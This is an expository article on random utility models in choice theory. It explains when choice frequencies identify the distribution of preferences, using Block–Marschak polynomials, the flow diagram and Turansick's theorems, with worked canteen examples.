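# Random utility models: when choice data identify the distribution of preferences, and the case of two preferences

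## Choice frequencies and distributions over preferences

A random utility model is a theory of choice for people who do not always choose the same thing. Such variation appears in psychologists' experiments on perception and in economists' experiments on choice, as Strzalecki notes in *Random Utility* (2025). The model attributes the variation to preferences. It assumes a fixed probability distribution over rankings of the options. The chooser takes the best available option according to a ranking drawn at random from that distribution.

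Computing choice frequencies from the distribution of preferences takes only addition. Recovering the distribution from the frequencies is harder and often impossible, because very different distributions can produce the same frequencies. An observer with perfect data on choices may still not know which preferences people have or how common each one is.

### Three options

Suppose a researcher records how often people choose each of three options, a, b and c, from every set of two or three.

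| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| {a, b} | 0.55 | 0.45 | – |
| {a, c} | 0.60 | – | 0.40 |
| {b, c} | – | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A menu is the set of options on offer, and each row of the table describes one menu. The whole table is a stochastic choice function, which gives the probability of choosing each option from each menu. The probability of choosing x from menu A is usually written p(x, A), so here p(a, {a, b}) = 0.55.

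A preference order ranks all the options without ties. "abc" is short for the order in which a is best and c is worst. Three options can be ordered in six ways. The following weights on these orders generate the table.

| Order | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

To get the entry for a in the menu {a, b}, add the weights of all the orders that put a above b. These are abc, acb and cab, and 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.55. It makes no difference where c stands in them, since c is not on offer. In the full menu a has to beat both rivals, so only abc and acb count, and the entry is 0.40. In general, if μ(r) is the weight of order r,

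p(x, A) = the sum of μ(r) over all orders r that rank x first among the options in A.

The distribution μ is the random utility model, and its support is the set of orders with positive weight, here all six. The weights must be the same for every menu. The word "utility" comes from another way of writing the model, in which each option has a numerical utility that depends on a random state. Manzini and Mariotti (2016), in *Dual Random Utility Maximisation*, point out that random rankings can replace these utilities as long as ties have probability zero.

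The formula implies that adding options to a menu never raises the choice probability of an option already there. This property is called Regularity (some authors call it Monotonicity). It holds because any order that ranks an option first in the larger menu also ranks it first in the smaller one. In the table, the probability of choosing a falls from 0.55 to 0.40 when c joins the menu {a, b}. If people instead chose a 30 percent of the time from {a, b} and 40 percent of the time from {a, b, c}, no distribution over orders could account for their choices. Such patterns do occur, and Manzini and Mariotti include among them the attraction effect, in which a new option makes an existing one more popular.

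The size of the fall also gives the weight of one order. When c is added, the choice switches from a to c only under orders that rank c above a and a above b. The only such order is cab, so its weight must be 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. The same subtraction gives the weights of the other five orders, so only one distribution can produce the table. More generally, with three options, a table comes from some distribution exactly when it satisfies Regularity, as Caliari and Petri recall in *Irrational Random Utility Models* (2024), and that distribution is unique.

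### Fit and uniqueness

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone anticipated the idea of random preferences by treating a person's assessment of an object as a draw from a normal distribution. Block and Marschak (1959) stated the problem in terms of random orders in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*. The paper appeared in a volume on probability and statistics the following year. Economic theory usually assumed that people choose consistently every time. Block and Marschak thought experience gave this little support, and wanted to require consistency in the choice probabilities instead.

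A distribution over orders can generate a table of choice probabilities only if the table satisfies regularity, but with four or more options regularity is not enough. Block and Marschak introduced certain signed sums of choice probabilities, the Block–Marschak polynomials, and in 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that a distribution generating the table exists exactly when none of these sums is negative, as Turansick recounts in *Identification in the Random Utility Model* (2021).

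The question also has a geometric answer. A single order fixes one choice from every menu, so it can be written as a list of zeros and ones. A random utility model is a weighted average of such lists, so the tables that fit the model form a solid with flat faces whose corners are the single orders. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye 2019) uses this geometry to give a one-paragraph proof of a test that goes back to Daniel McFadden and Marcel Richter. The test requires that, for any collection of events of the form "the choice from this menu falls in this subset", with repeats allowed, the probabilities add up to no more than the largest number of those events that a single order can satisfy.

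Suppose, for instance, that people choose a over b, b over c, and c over a, each with probability 0.7. A preference order can agree with at most two of these three comparisons, so under any distribution over preferences the three probabilities sum to at most 2. Here they sum to 2.1, so no distribution fits. The test doesn't need data on the full menu {a, b, c} and can be applied to any collection of menus the researcher has observed.

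Choice probabilities that pass such a test may fit more than one distribution. A distribution is *identified* when the choice probabilities determine it uniquely. With three options, the distribution is always identified. Peter Fishburn showed with a small example in 1998 that it generally is not when there are four or more.

An analyst can sometimes restore uniqueness by restricting in advance the class of distributions considered, so a claim that a distribution is identified is incomplete unless the class is specified. Caliari and Petri describe a case in which the order abcd has weight 1/4 and badc has weight 3/4. No other distribution with at most two orders gives the same choice probabilities, but one with three orders does. The weights are therefore identified among two-order models but not among all random utility models. Lin (2026), in *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected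 Utility*, finds the same dependence for choices among lotteries, where uniqueness holds for some classes of risk preferences and fails for others that look very similar.

### Four options

Four is the smallest number of options for which choice probabilities can fail to identify the distribution of preferences. For example, suppose a canteen serves two hot dishes, a and b, and two salads, c and d. Everybody prefers either hot dish to either salad. Diners choose a over b with probability 0.6, and c over d with the same probability. These facts determine the choice probabilities for all eleven menus with at least two options.

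| Menus | Choice probabilities |
|---|---|
| {a, b}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, c, d} | a 0.6, b 0.4 |
| {a, c}, {a, d}, {a, c, d} | a 1 |
| {b, c}, {b, d}, {b, c, d} | b 1 |
| {c, d} | c 0.6, d 0.4 |

Only the orders abcd, abdc, bacd and badc can have positive weight. Giving abcd weight 0.6 and badc weight 0.4 reproduces the table, but so do other weights. Fishburn's example has the same structure, with one half in place of 0.6 and 0.4.

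### One chooser or many

So far it has not mattered who makes the choices. On the individual reading, one person makes them all, and that person's preference order varies. Manzini and Mariotti give the examples of someone who pursues long-run aims in a "cool" state but gives in to temptation in a "hot" one, and of a shopper who is in a hurry on some days. A store's scanner data can show what the shopper bought and what was on the shelves, but not whether the shopper was short of time. On this reading, the frequencies describe the same person's repeated choices, and a weight of 0.6 on an order means that the person chooses by that order 60 percent of the time.

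On the population reading, each person has one stable preference order, orders differ across people, and 0.6 is the share of people who hold the order in question. An observer of a population typically doesn't know which choices were made by the same person. In an example from Chambers and Echenique's *Stochastic Choice* (2016), the observer knows how many customers bought Italian wine in a wine store and how many bought French cheese in a cheese store, but not whether they were the same customers. Some cases fall between the population and individual readings. For example, a household's purchases form a single record, but two partners with different tastes may take turns doing the shopping.

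The population reading requires people who face different menus to have the same mix of preferences. Otherwise, the rows of the table describe different populations. This assumption fails if, for example, a shop stocks what its neighbourhood likes. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) studies menus that depend on preferences. It shows that if the same rule assigns menus in several markets, and preferences differ between the markets in a way that satisfies a rank condition, then the frequencies of menus and choices together determine both the rule and the choice probabilities needed for prediction.

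A good fit also does not show that the people in the population have preference orders at all. Caliari and Petri give the example of a restaurant that serves chicken, steak and frogs' legs. Half the diners rank chicken first, steak second and frogs' legs last. The other half also rank frogs' legs last but prefer steak to chicken. The choice frequencies would be the same if instead half the diners chose chicken over steak but switched to steak when frogs' legs were on the menu, and the other half did the opposite. Neither pattern fits any ranking, but the two inconsistencies cancel out.

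In this example the cancelling is sensitive to the exact split. If the original split is 51 to 49, at least 2 percent of the diners must really hold the chicken-first order. Cancelling is easier when preferences are more varied. For three options, Caliari and Petri's general condition is that each option's choice probabilities, added over the three menus that contain it, total no more than 2, because an inconsistent chooser can pick the same option from at most two of those menus. In the table for a, b and c above, the totals are 1.55, 1.25 and 1.20. So a population with no consistent members could have produced that table, even though only one distribution over orders fits it. This result shows that such a population is possible, but gives no reason to think that real populations are like that. We could distinguish the two kinds of population with data that followed individuals from menu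 to menu.

### Why it matters which distribution is right

If the table covers every menu, all the distributions that fit it give the same frequencies for every menu, so a canteen that only wants to know how much of each dish to cook does not need to know which distribution is correct. If some menus are missing, distributions that agree on the observed menus may disagree about the others. One can then only put bounds on the missing probabilities, an approach that Charles Manski developed in 2007. Turansick points out more generally that, given the model, counterfactual predictions are safe when the distribution is identified, but may differ between fitting distributions when it is not.

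Even complete data do not answer questions about how the same people choose from one occasion to the next. If the canteen's hot kitchen closes tomorrow, the table is compatible with anywhere from one third to all of the diners who took a today switching to c.

The same problem affects welfare judgements. Suppose the canteen stops offering a on hot-food days, leaving b, and stops offering c on salad days, leaving d. Each change disappoints 60 percent of the diners. These may be the same 60 percent both times, with the other 40 percent losing nothing, or only 20 percent may lose out twice and everybody else once. A manager who would accept small losses spread over many people, but not a group that loses every time, needs to know which case holds and cannot tell from the choice frequencies.

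The choice frequencies also leave the makeup of the population uncertain. Two camps that disagree about both the hot dishes and the salads can produce the same frequencies as three groups with more mixed tastes. In Fishburn's version, where the splits are even, two distributions with no preference order in common fit the same data, so an analyst may not even learn which types of people exist.

Much of this no longer applies when one person draws a new preference order independently at every choice. Today's dish carries no information about tomorrow's, and a complete table of choice frequencies already contains every probability that anyone could check. We still don't know what the person is like, for instance whether they switch between two settled moods or among three.

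## Why choice frequencies do not determine the distribution

Fishburn's example compares two populations choosing among four options. In the first, half the people have the order abcd and the other half have badc. In the second, half have abdc and half have bacd. The two populations share no preference order, but their choice frequencies are the same. When a menu contains both a and b, half of each population takes a and half takes b. When it contains only one of them, everybody takes that one. From {c, d}, half take c and half take d.

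The populations differ in which tastes the same people hold. In the first, the people who prefer a to b are the ones who prefer c to d. In the second, they are the ones who prefer d to c. To detect this difference, an observer would have to know how the same person ranks both pairs, but a choice from a menu reveals only the chooser's best option in it. If a or b is on the menu, the choice reveals nothing about c and d, and a choice from {c, d} reveals nothing about a and b. Turansick calls this the heart of the identification problem. The data give the probability that a person prefers w to x and the probability that a person prefers y to z, but not always the probability that a person has both preferences.

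### Block–Marschak polynomials

The Block–Marschak polynomials measure exactly how much the choice frequencies reveal. For an option x and a set A that contains it, let q(x, A) be the total weight of the orders that rank the options outside A first, in any sequence, then x, then the rest of A, in any sequence. With four options a, b, c and d, for example, q(c, {c, d}) is the combined weight of abcd and bacd.

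An analyst can compute these weights without knowing the distribution. Doignon and Saito (2022), in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, give a short derivation that goes back to Samuel Fiorini. Suppose an order picks x from a menu S, and let T consist of x and everything that the order ranks below x. Then T contains S, and it is the only set whose q-value for x includes this order. Adding up over all orders gives

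p(x, S) = the sum of q(x, T) over all sets T that contain S.

We can solve this equation from the largest menu down. In the full set, q(x, A) is simply the probability of choosing x. If A lacks one option, q(x, A) is the probability of choosing x from A minus the probability of choosing it from the full set. If A lacks two options, subtract the probabilities for the two menus that restore one of them, and then add back the probability for the full set, which has been subtracted twice. The general formula is

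q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^|B∖A| p(x, B), summed over all menus B that contain A,

where |B∖A| is the number of options in B that are not in A. The three-option table in the previous section already contained one such calculation. The fall from 0.55 to 0.40 in the probability of choosing a, which gave the weight of cab, was q(a, {a, b}).

Falmagne's 1978 theorem implies that a distribution generates a given table of choice frequencies exactly when, for every x and A, it puts weight q(x, A) on the corresponding group of orders. The choice frequencies therefore fix the weights of these groups and place no other restriction on the distribution.

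In the canteen example, where a and b are the hot dishes and c and d are the salads, 24 of the 32 polynomials are zero. The other eight are as follows.

| Polynomial | Calculation | Value | Orders included |
|---|---|---|---|
| q(a, {a, b, c, d}) | 0.6 | 0.6 | abcd, abdc |
| q(b, {a, b, c, d}) | 0.4 | 0.4 | bacd, badc |
| q(b, {b, c, d}) | 1 − 0.4 | 0.6 | abcd, abdc |
| q(a, {a, c, d}) | 1 − 0.6 | 0.4 | bacd, badc |
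| q(c, {c, d}) | 0.6 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 0.6 | abcd, bacd |
| q(d, {c, d}) | 0.4 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 0.4 | abdc, badc |
| q(d, {d}) | 1 − 0.4 | 0.6 | abcd, bacd |
| q(c, {c}) | 1 − 0.6 | 0.4 | abdc, badc |

The last column omits orders that rank a salad above a hot dish, because they have weight zero. Each row then contains two orders, so no row isolates the weight of any one order, and the weights remain undetermined.

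### The flow diagram

Fiorini turned the polynomials into a graph, which Turansick calls the probability flow diagram. It has a node for every set of options, including the empty set. For each option x in a set A, an edge with weight q(x, A) runs from A to A without x. A preference order is a path from the full set to the empty set that removes the best option first, then the second best, and so on.

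For the canteen, most of the edges have weight zero, so we leave them out. Two edges leave the full set {a, b, c, d}. One removes a and leads to {b, c, d} with weight 0.6, and the other removes b and leads to {a, c, d} with weight 0.4. The only edge from {b, c, d} removes b, and the only edge from {a, c, d} removes a, so both lead to {c, d}, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. Two edges also leave {c, d}. One removes c and leads to {d} with weight 0.6, and the other removes d and leads to {c} with weight 0.4. The last two edges lead from {d} and {c} to the empty set.

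At every node between the full set and the empty set, the weight coming in equals the weight going out. Both equal the total weight of the orders that rank the options in that set below all others. But the diagram doesn't show how the weight from each incoming edge divides among the outgoing edges. Similarly, if we count the cars that enter and leave a junction by each road, we still don't know how many of the cars from the north turned east.

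### All the explanations of the canteen's table

Many distributions over preference orders generate the canteen's table. Only abcd, abdc, bacd and badc can have positive weight, because any other order would use an edge with weight zero. Let t be the weight of abdc. The orders that begin with a have total weight 0.6, so abcd has weight 0.6 − t. The orders that rank c above d also have total weight 0.6, so bacd has weight t. The orders that begin with b have total weight 0.4, so badc has weight 0.4 − t. No weight can be negative, so t can take any value from 0 to 0.4, and each value gives a different distribution that generates the table.

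| Order | Weight | t = 0 | t = 0.24 | t = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| abcd | 0.6 − t | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| abdc | t | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| bacd | t | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| badc | 0.4 − t | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

At t = 0 there are two groups of diners, who disagree about both the hot dishes and the salads. At t = 0.24 the two tastes are independent, because the weight of abcd is 0.36, which is 0.6 times 0.6. At t = 0.4 there are three groups, and nobody prefers both b to a and d to c. The share of diners who prefer both a to b and c to d is the weight of abcd, so it can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. In Fishburn's version the splits are even, t runs from 0 to 0.5, and his two populations are the cases t = 0 and t = 0.5.

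The limits 0.2 and 0.6 are Fréchet bounds. If two events have probabilities P and Q, the probability that both occur is at most the smaller of P and Q, and at least P + Q − 1 (or zero, if that number is negative). *Identifying the Distribution of Welfare from Discrete Choice* (2023) applies these bounds to the share of people who choose one option before a price change and another after it. Data on separate groups before and after the change give the probability of each choice but not how often the same person makes both, so they only bound the share. Assuming that utility is monotone can narrow the range.

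For more complicated questions, the analyst can compute the limits with a linear program. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues) treats the weights of the orders as the unknowns. The weights must reproduce the observed frequencies, and the program finds the largest and smallest possible share of people whose preferences have a given feature. The paper also considers the assumption that everybody prefers products with more of a desirable characteristic, but this does not restore full identification.

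The same ambiguity can arise even when people don't all agree, as they do in the canteen, that hot dishes are better than salads. Suppose all 24 orders of four options are equally common, so each has weight 1/24. If the people with orders abcd and badc switch to abdc and bacd, the first two orders disappear and the other two double in weight, but no choice frequency changes.

Doignon and Saito describe the general form of this exchange. Suppose two paths reach the same node by different routes and later separate. If they exchange their continuations from that node, the two new paths together use the same edges as the old ones, so all the polynomials stay the same. In terms of preferences, two people whose rankings begin with the same options in a different order exchange their rankings of the remaining options. Turansick proves that every complete table with more than one explanation permits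 an exchange of this kind.

### What the frequencies always reveal

All explanations of a complete table agree on every q(x, A), and so on anything computed from these numbers. Adding q(x, A) over all sets A of a given size gives the share of people who rank x in a particular place. In the canteen, 60 percent rank c third and 40 percent rank it last, whatever the value of t. The same numbers also give the share of people for whom any given group of options fills the top places.

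The choice frequencies also determine the answer to every question about only three options, because the menus made up of those three form a three-option table, which is consistent with only one distribution of preferences. A question can be left unanswered only if it involves both a comparison of a with b and a separate comparison of c with d.

Sher and colleagues show that choice frequencies also determine the answers to some questions about welfare, such as what proportion of people prefer one menu to another, or to two others. Suppose the canteen could serve either {a, d} or {b, c}. Diners prefer the menu that contains their favorite of the four dishes, so the 60 percent who would choose a or d from the full menu prefer {a, d}.

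### Counting the unknowns

With n options there are n! preference orders, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. A distribution assigns each order a probability, and these probabilities sum to 1, so it has n! − 1 unknowns. A menu of k options has k − 1 independent choice probabilities, because the last one follows from the others. The total over all menus is (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 1.

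| Number of options | Unknown weights | Free choice probabilities | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | 23 | 17 | 6 |
| 5 | 119 | 49 | 70 |
| 6 | 719 | 129 | 590 |

With ten options there are more than 3.6 million unknowns and only 4,097 free choice probabilities. Doignon and Saito prove that the tables generated by random utility models vary in as many independent directions as there are free choice probabilities. Their formula for this number is the flow diagram's edges minus its nodes plus one, which for four options gives 32 − 16 + 1 = 17.

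Geometrically, the tables of choice frequencies that fit the model form a solid, and each corner is the table produced by a single preference order. To explain a table by a distribution of preferences is to write it as a weighted average of the corners, with each order's share as its weight. With three options, the solid has six corners in five dimensions, which makes it a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. Each point in a simplex is a weighted average of the corners in exactly one way, so each table comes from exactly one distribution.

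In a square, by contrast, the centre is halfway between each pair of opposite corners. Fishburn's four orders form a square, with one side measuring the share of people who prefer a to b and the other measuring the share who prefer c to d. The orders abcd and badc are at opposite corners, and so are abdc and bacd. Each of Fishburn's two populations is split equally between one of these pairs, so both produce the choice frequencies at the centre. The canteen's table is a point slightly off the centre.

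If every Block–Marschak polynomial of a four-option table is positive, the distributions that explain the table vary in six independent directions. The distributions that explain the canteen's table vary in only one, because they must all give zero weight to twenty of the 24 orders.

The same arithmetic limits how much an analyst can gain by ruling out preferences in advance. Chambers and Turansick (2024) show in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice* that, for n options, a list of permitted orders can guarantee a unique explanation only if it contains at most (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 2 orders, one more than the number of free choice probabilities. The limit is 18 of the 24 orders for four options and 50 of the 120 for five. For nine options, the analyst would have to exclude more than 99.5 percent of all orders. Even a short list may not guarantee a unique explanation, since the canteen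 example is ambiguous with only four orders.

### Choices from pairs

So far, the observer has seen choices from every menu. Many studies in psychology, economics and operations research consider only choices between two options. The distribution of preferences can then be undetermined even when there are only three options in total.

Suppose half of one population ranks the options abc, from best to worst, and half ranks them cba, while in another population half rank them bac and half cab. In both populations, each option is chosen over each of the others half the time. Choices from pairs give only three frequencies, which are too few to determine the shares of the six possible rankings, since five of those shares are unknown even though all six must sum to one. If all three options are available, however, nobody in the first population chooses b, while half of the second population does.

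Here, unlike in the canteen, the explanations imply different choice probabilities for a menu the observer has not seen, and the observer may want to predict them. If all we know is that each pair splits evenly, the probability of choosing b from the full menu can be anything from 0 to 0.5, where the upper limit follows from regularity.

Choices from pairs are sometimes enough to determine the distribution of preferences. Turansick points out that if everybody chooses a over b, a over c, and b over c, then everybody has the order abc. But this works because everybody makes the same choice from each pair.

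It is also harder to tell whether choices from pairs fit the model. Stoye notes that checking every group of three for cycles like the one in the previous section is enough when there are at most five options, but not when there are more. Doignon and Saito report a proof by Fishburn and Falmagne that no finite set of simple conditions works for every number of options, and they think a manageable description probably cannot be found.

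When firms change what they offer, they need to predict choices from menus they have not observed. A streaming service may want to know how many people would watch a film if it added several other titles to its catalogue. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (Scheid, Wan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the highest and lowest answers compatible with choices from the menus already observed. The method allows any distribution of tastes, and a person with given tastes may still choose with some randomness. If the observed choices impose r restrictions, r + 2 types of taste are enough to produce any answer in the range. But choosing the possible types in advance can make the range look narrower than it is. The paper also gives conditions under which an analyst can attach standard errors to the two limits. Without them, this may be impossible because the limits can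 change abruptly with the data.

### Populations that include irrational choosers

In all the explanations so far, each person chooses according to a preference order. Without that requirement, many more populations become possible explanations. Caliari and Petri call a person irrational if no single preference order accounts for their choices across menus. Such a person chooses some option from one menu but rejects it in a smaller menu where it is still available. The diners who switched between chicken and steak when frogs' legs appeared were irrational in this sense.

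Caliari and Petri's condition for three options, given in the previous section, extends to any number of options. Let K be the number of menus with at least two options. For each preference order, we leave out the menu that contains only its two worst options and add up the probabilities that people choose the order's best available option from each of the other K − 1 menus. An all-irrational population is possible exactly when this sum is at most K − 2 for every preference order.

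The condition is necessary for the same reason as with three options. Either choice between the two worst options fits a preference order, so someone who agrees with the order in all K − 1 menus must be rational. An irrational person therefore agrees with it in at most K − 2. Caliari and Petri prove that the condition is also sufficient.

For the canteen K is 11, so the limit is 9. The order abcd has the largest sum. Its best-ranked option has probability 0.6 in the four menus that contain both a and b, and probability 1 in the other six, so the sum is 8.4. This satisfies the condition, so we can construct a suitable population. In it, 70 percent of the diners choose a from three of the menus that contain both hot dishes and b from the fourth. The other 30 percent choose b from three of them and a from the fourth. If the exceptional menus are spread evenly within each group, a's share in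 each of the four is 0.7 × 3/4 + 0.3 × 1/4 = 0.6. From the other menus, the diners choose as before. This population produces the same table of choice frequencies, although none of its diners has a stable ranking of the two hot dishes.

This works even though each diner departs from a preference order in only one menu. Caliari and Petri show that such mild irrationality is always enough.

If 75 percent of the diners chose a over b, and 75 percent chose a from each of the other three menus, the sum would be exactly 9. If all the diners were irrational, each would then have to choose b from exactly one of the four menus, with a quarter of the diners making the exception in each menu. The irrational explanation is therefore unique except for how the choices between c and d line up with the exceptions. The rational explanation remains undetermined. At 80 percent the sum is 9.2, which is 0.2 above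 the limit, so at least 20 percent of the diners must be rational. Caliari and Petri prove that the excess always gives the smallest possible share of rational people.

Almost every table that fits a random utility model is compatible with at least a few irrational people. The only exceptions are tables from populations in which everybody has the same preference order, though people may disagree about the two worst options. An all-irrational population requires more diverse preferences. It is always possible if no preference order has more than a quarter of the weight, and impossible if one order has more than (K − 2)/(K − 1) of the weight, which is 90 percent for four options. As the number of options grows, even the tables that rule out an all-irrational population are close to tables that allow one. With five options, no choice probability needs to change by more than 0.04.

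But these populations rely on mistakes that offset each other. Suppose people choose among chicken, steak and frogs' legs, and the rational ones are spread evenly over all six preference orders. Suppose also that every irrational person makes the same mistake, choosing chicken when all three dishes are available but steak when frogs' legs are not. Then the choice frequencies fit a random utility model only if at least 6/7 of the population is rational. If some people make the opposite mistake, the irrational share can be as high as a third when the first mistake is twice as common, and 100% when the two are equally common. Caliari and Petri also find that almost all explanations in which everyone is irrational are ruled out if irrational people's behaviour has to vary along a single dimension. Real mistakes may well have common causes, so the fact that an irrational explanation exists is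 a weak reason to believe it.

A test of a random utility model cannot be used to test individual rationality. Caliari and Petri give an example in which consumers buy two goods under two different budgets. Each budget has two segments, and of the four possible pairs of choices, only choosing the first segment both times is irrational. If half the consumers choose the first segment under each budget, the data fit a random utility model, but anywhere from none to half of the consumers may be irrational. If instead everyone chooses the first segment under the first budget and 10 percent choose it under the second, the data do not fit the model, even though exactly 10 percent of consumers are irrational, a fifth of the maximum in the first case.

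The choice of explanation also affects conclusions about what people value. In the version where half the consumers choose each segment, if everyone is rational, then half place a high value on one good relative to the other, and half place a low value on it. If some consumers can be irrational, all of them may value the two goods about equally, with half choosing inconsistently. A policy that shifts spending towards one good would create winners and losers in the first population, but not necessarily in the second.

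## When a data set has only one explanation

Some tables of choice frequencies can be explained by only one distribution over preference orders. Most research on identification restricts the model so that every table that fits it has a single explanation. Turansick leaves the model unrestricted and asks which tables have a single explanation, partly because the usual restrictions imply behaviour that people do not show.

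### Paths that meet and separate again

In the flow diagram, a preference order is a path from the full set of options to the empty set, and each edge removes the best remaining option. Turansick calls a path supported if every edge on it has positive weight. An order can have positive weight in some explanation of the table exactly when its path is supported.

Turansick's first theorem is that the table has a single explanation exactly when no two supported paths reach the same node by different edges and later separate. This condition covers both paths that separate at that node and paths that share a few more edges first.

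The canteen's table fails this test. The path of abcd goes from {b, c, d} to {c, d} and then to {d}. The path of badc goes from {a, c, d} to {c, d} and then to {c}.

Suppose instead that 60 percent of the diners have the order abcd and 40 percent have bcda. Both groups prefer b to c and c to d, but the first group ranks a first and the second ranks it last.

| Order | Weight | Nodes between the full set and the empty set |
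|---|---|---|
| abcd | 0.6 | {b, c, d}, {c, d}, {d} |
| bcda | 0.4 | {a, c, d}, {a, d}, {a} |

These paths share no intermediate node, and no other path is supported, so the table passes the test. If the model is correct, the choice frequencies alone show that there are only these two types of diner, in these proportions.

We can add the orders cdab and dabc without losing uniqueness, because all four paths still have separate intermediate nodes. Chambers and Turansick discuss this set of orders, which social choice theorists call a Latin square. Social choice theorists use it to show that majority preferences can be cyclic. If the four orders are equally common, three quarters of people prefer a to b, three quarters prefer b to c, three quarters prefer c to d, and three quarters prefer d to a. Despite this cycle, the choice frequencies still determine how many people hold each order.

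### Why the test works

First suppose that two supported paths meet and later separate. Swapping their ends gives two new paths made of the same edges. Let r be the smallest weight on these edges. The edge with weight r lies on one of the old paths and one of the new ones.

To build one explanation, we assign weight r to the old path's order and subtract r from every edge on that path. The edge that had weight r now has none. At every intermediate node, the weight coming in still equals the weight going out, so we can divide what remains into full paths. We take the edge with the smallest positive weight left, find a path through it, assign that weight to the path's order, subtract it from every edge on the path, and repeat until nothing is left. The resulting distribution fits the table but gives no weight to the new path's order, because that path contains the used-up edge. If we start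 with the new path instead, its order gets weight r, which gives a second explanation.

In the canteen example, r is 0.4, the weight of the edge that removes b from the full set. Starting with badc gives badc a weight of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for abcd. Starting with bacd gives bacd a weight of 0.4 and leaves 0.4 for abdc and 0.2 for abcd. These two explanations are the ends of the range found earlier.

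Now suppose that no two supported paths meet and later separate. As we move down any supported path, other supported paths may leave it or join it, but none can leave after any has joined. If one path joined and another left further down, we could follow the first until it joined, continue along the shared route, and then leave with the second. That combined path would be supported, and it would meet the original path and then separate from it, which contradicts the assumption.

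All the departures therefore come before all the arrivals, and between them is an edge that no other supported path uses. In every explanation, the order has the same weight as that edge. This holds for every supported path, so there is only one explanation.

### Checking the orders directly

Turansick's second theorem gives a test that does not require the flow diagram. Take any distribution that fits the table. Another distribution also fits exactly when two orders with positive weight meet three conditions:

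- for some number k, the same k options fill the top k places in both orders;
- the two orders rank these k options differently;
- the two orders also rank the remaining options differently.

The orders abcd and badc meet all three conditions with k = 2. The orders abcd and bcda do not meet them for any k, because their top options (a and b), top pairs ({a, b} and {b, c}) and top threes ({a, b, c} and {b, c, d}) all differ.

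It may seem risky to check only the orders in one explanation, since another explanation could contain different ones. But suppose weight enters a node by at least two edges and leaves by at least two. If any two orders that entered by different edges always left by the same edge, all the weight would leave by that edge. So every explanation must contain two orders that both enter and leave differently. (When paths share several edges before separating, Turansick applies a similar argument to the shortest such stretch.)

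An analyst can therefore find one distribution by standard computational methods and then compare its orders in pairs. With 20 orders, this takes 190 comparisons. The sizes of the weights do not matter as long as they are all positive. The canteen's table would be ambiguous with any split between abcd and badc, and the table from abcd and bcda would likewise have only one explanation however the weights were divided.

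The test covers all random utility models, so an analyst who has already excluded some orders may be able to identify more. Chambers and Turansick consider a population that can contain only abcd, badc and abdc. Only badc begins with b, and only abcd ranks c above d, so the choice frequencies determine the weights of those two orders, and abdc has the rest. The distribution still fails Turansick's test if abcd and badc both have positive weight, because they could trade their last two alternatives to produce abdc and bacd, and the test allows bacd even though this analyst has excluded it.

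Turansick also shows that if a table has more than one explanation, the smaller table for some set of four of its options does too. So if the smaller table for every set of four options has only one explanation, the whole table also has only one.

The converse is false, and adding an option can sometimes resolve an ambiguity. Suppose 60 percent of the canteen's diners hold abcd and 40 percent hold badc. Now add a fifth dish, e, which the first camp likes best and the second likes least. The orders become eabcd and badce, which have different top dishes and different sets of dishes in their top two, top three and top four places. The five-option table therefore has a single explanation, although the table for a, b, c and d alone has many. When e is on the menu with c and d, 60 percent choose e and the rest choose d. When it is on the menu with a and b, 60 percent choose e and the rest choose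 b. Since 60 percent also choose e from the full menu, these are the same people each time, so the diners who prefer b to a are the ones who prefer d to c.

### Which types exist

A researcher might care less about the exact shares than about which preference orders occur. Turansick's third theorem implies that a complete table determines which orders occur (the support) only if it has just one explanation, in which case it also determines the shares. The proof uses the two explanations constructed above, since one gives positive weight to an order that the other leaves out.

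Even when a data set has more than one explanation, we can sometimes tell from it whether a particular order occurs. In the canteen, abcd occurs in every explanation, 20 orders occur in none, and the other three occur in some but not others.

Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, show that two distributions fit the same complete table exactly when a finite sequence of exchanges of ends turns one into the other. Sometimes more than one exchange is needed. In their example with six options, a third of the population has each of the orders abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe. The first two can exchange ends after {a, b}, which produces abefcd and bacdef. The new order bacdef has the same top four options as cdbafe, so these two can then exchange their last two places. A third of the population then has each of the orders abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef, and none of the original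 orders remains.

This also makes it easier to calculate how common a given type could be. An analyst can start from one explanation and search over the amounts exchanged, instead of searching over the weights of all the orders. Caradonna and Turansick apply this to four types of voter choosing among transport policies, with the same four orders as in the canteen. Suppose that in one explanation 3/8 of the voters have the order abdc, 1/4 have abcd, 1/4 have badc and 1/8 have bacd. Then the true share with abdc could be anywhere from 1/4 to 5/8. This calculation has one unknown, whereas a general distribution over the orders of four options has 23.

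### Three options, and populations with every preference

With three options, the distribution is always unique because two orders can meet the three conditions above only if there are at least four options. The shared top group must contain at least two options, which the orders rank differently, and there must be at least two more below it.

With four or more options, a distribution that gives every order positive weight (full support) is never the only one that explains the data. McClellon (2015) proved this in *Unique Random Utility Representations*, before Turansick. It follows directly from the second theorem, because a full support always includes a pair like abcd and badc. Turansick adds a version that requires only the choice frequencies. If every Block–Marschak polynomial is positive, every path is supported, so the table has more than one explanation. This applies to tables that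 follow Luce's rule.

Voting theory often assumes that voters may hold any preference order. With four or more options, choice frequencies cannot confirm that every order occurs. To confirm this, we would need every explanation of the frequencies to have full support. The support would then be unique, so by the third theorem the distribution would be unique too, but a distribution with full support is never unique. Choice frequencies that fit the model can show that not every order occurs, but only if some Block–Marschak polynomial is exactly zero.

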